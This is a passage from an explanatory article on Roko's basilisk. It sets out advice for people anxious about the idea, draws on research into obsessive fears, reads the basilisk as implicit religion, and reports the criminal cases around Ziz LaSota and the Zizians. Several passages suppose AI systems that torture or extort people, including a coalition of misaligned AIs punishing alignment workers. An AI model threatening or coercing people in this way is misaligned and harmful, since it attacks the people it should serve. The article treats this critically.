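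- If the thoughts are persistent and intrusive, ask a psychiatrist about depression or anxiety. Raemon guesses that this is relevant for more than 30 per cent of people who have been anxious about the subject for over a month.

None of this is based on a clinical trial. Raemon writes that he doesn't know what works and had never seen anyone go from very worried to not worried. He does know roughly a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously and live contentedly. That shows the ideas needn't cause distress, but these people may never have been frightened.

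Psychologists have better evidence about similar fears in obsessive-compulsive disorder. People with the disorder often ask for reassurance again and again, because each answer brings only brief relief before a new doubt appears. In a standard treatment called exposure and response prevention, they face the feared thought without using their usual ways of relieving the fear. Randomized trials have found that this helps many patients, which suggests that someone who keeps looking for one more rebuttal to the basilisk would do better to stop. However, the tr participants had a diagnosed disorder, and someone who fears the basilisk may not.

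Simply trying not to think about the subject may be less effective. In 1987 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues asked students not to think about a white bear. The students couldn't keep it out of their minds, and afterwards they thought about it more than students who had been free to think about it from the start. The effect was weaker when students had a red Volkswagen to think about instead, which fits Raemon's suggestion of finding another interest.

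A commenter on Raemon's post objected that frightened people would resent being told to move on without an argument. Raemon agreed that this was a difficulty. He thinks AI is at least moderately likely to kill everyone this century and doesn't want people to dismiss that danger because it is upsetting, but a newcomer may find the arguments for AI risk and for acausal extortion equally bewildering. The commenter proposed a more useful distinction, based on whether people can make progress on a question. If they can't, they can reasonably set it aside, even if it would matter a great deal were progress possible. Alignment offers practical problems to work on, but an anxious person dwelling on acausal extortion has nothing comparable to do.

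### The basilisk as implicit religion

Clinicians also recognize a religious form of obsessive fear, called scrupulosity, in which a believer can't stop wondering whether she has sinned. Catholic priests have traditionally told such people to keep to one confessor and not to repeat old confessions, much as Raemon recommends one or two conversations with a friend.

In a 2018 article in the journal *Implicit Religion*, the anthropologist Beth Singler treats the basilisk as an example of implicit religion, meaning commitments that take a religious form even among people who don't regard them as religious. In the title, she asks whether the basilisk is Roko's or Pascal's. Auerbach had already written in Slate that for Yudkowsky and many LessWrong users the singularity would produce "the machine equivalent of God itself".

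Roko's AI judges the dead, as God does in some religions. It also spares people who never heard of it, as some theologians have thought God would. This may explain why the story frightens people who have never studied decision theory, since they already know a religious version of it.

But an argument can resemble a religious doctrine and still be sound, so the resemblance doesn't show that this one is wrong. It also doesn't show that many people are committed to the basilisk as believers are to a religion. Most people who know about it treat it as a curiosity or a joke.

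### Ziz LaSota and the Zizians

The New York Times reported in 2025 that Ziz LaSota, a blogger from the rationalist community around LessWrong, was preoccupied with the basilisk. In a blog passage the newspaper quoted, she described coming to believe that if she kept trying to save the world, "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" would torture her until the end of the universe.

Unlike Roko's version, this threat is to punish people for working on alignment. A coalition of misaligned AIs partly avoids the problem of opposing threats, because AIs with different goals might all benefit if alignment fails. But Roko's AI could still make an opposing threat, and people would still have the problem of telling a real threat from a bluff.

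LaSota is now better known for her association with a group that outsiders call the Zizians. Authorities describe her as its leader. Her lawyers have told a court that she rejects the name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) links the group to six deaths.

| Date and place | Who died | Criminal case |
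|---|---|---|
| 2022, California | A member of the group, during an attack on the landlord Curtis Lind | Two other members awaiting trial over the attack as of January 2026 |
| 31 December 2022, Pennsylvania | Rita and Richard Zajko | Their daughter Michelle charged with murder in June 2026 |
| January 2025, California | Curtis Lind | Another member charged with killing him |
| 20 January 2025, Vermont | David Maland, a border agent, and Bauckholt, a member of the group | Teresa Youngblut charged with murder over Maland's death |

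These charges have not been proven in court. In February 2026, WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) reported that seven Zizians were in jail in three states, all awaiting trial. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them, Daniel Blank, left jail on bail later that month.

The Vermont shooting followed a traffic stop. The authorities accuse Youngblut of opening fire on border agents, one of whom fired back, wounding her and killing Bauckholt (Ramer, 2026, *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense*). She has pleaded not guilty and could face the death penalty. Her lawyers dispute the official account (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). By late September the two sides were still exchanging evidence, and the judge, frustrated by the delays, set another hearing for 23 November (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll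 do it’*).

Michelle Zajko denies killing her parents, and has suggested in court filings that her father may have shot her mother and then himself. The prosecutor says she did not act alone. ABC News reports that she is also charged with providing the gun that killed Maland.

As of March 2026, prosecutors had not charged LaSota with causing any of the six deaths. She is charged with obstructing the investigation into the Zajkos' deaths, and Maryland has charged her with trespassing and illegally possessing guns and drugs. In a separate federal case, prosecutors accuse her of possessing a gun while a fugitive. CP24's *leader of cultlike group linked to 6 deaths to be assessed* (2026) reports that her lawyer told the federal court in March that she might not be mentally competent to stand trial, and that the judge doubted her state trial would begin in June as planned. She said she wanted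 to represent herself, and Fenton's *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent herself in Maryland federal prosecution* (2026) reported on 12 November that she would do so in the federal case.

None of this shows that fear of the basilisk caused the violence. LaSota's blog records her own fear, which the people now facing murder charges may not have shared. By its own logic, that fear was a reason to stop trying to save the world, not to attack anyone. According to ABC News, members of the group also appear to have held radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights and gender identity. The dead include a landlord, a couple estranged from their daughter and a border agent who had stopped a car, and killing them would not have helped or hindered a hostile AI.

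Anna Salamon directs the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organization in the same community. Commenting on the group, she described a broader belief than the basilisk, that AI will either bring utopia or kill everybody, and called this "already a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". This belief could be only part of an explanation, since many people believe that AI might kill everyone and very few of them have joined anything like the Zizians.
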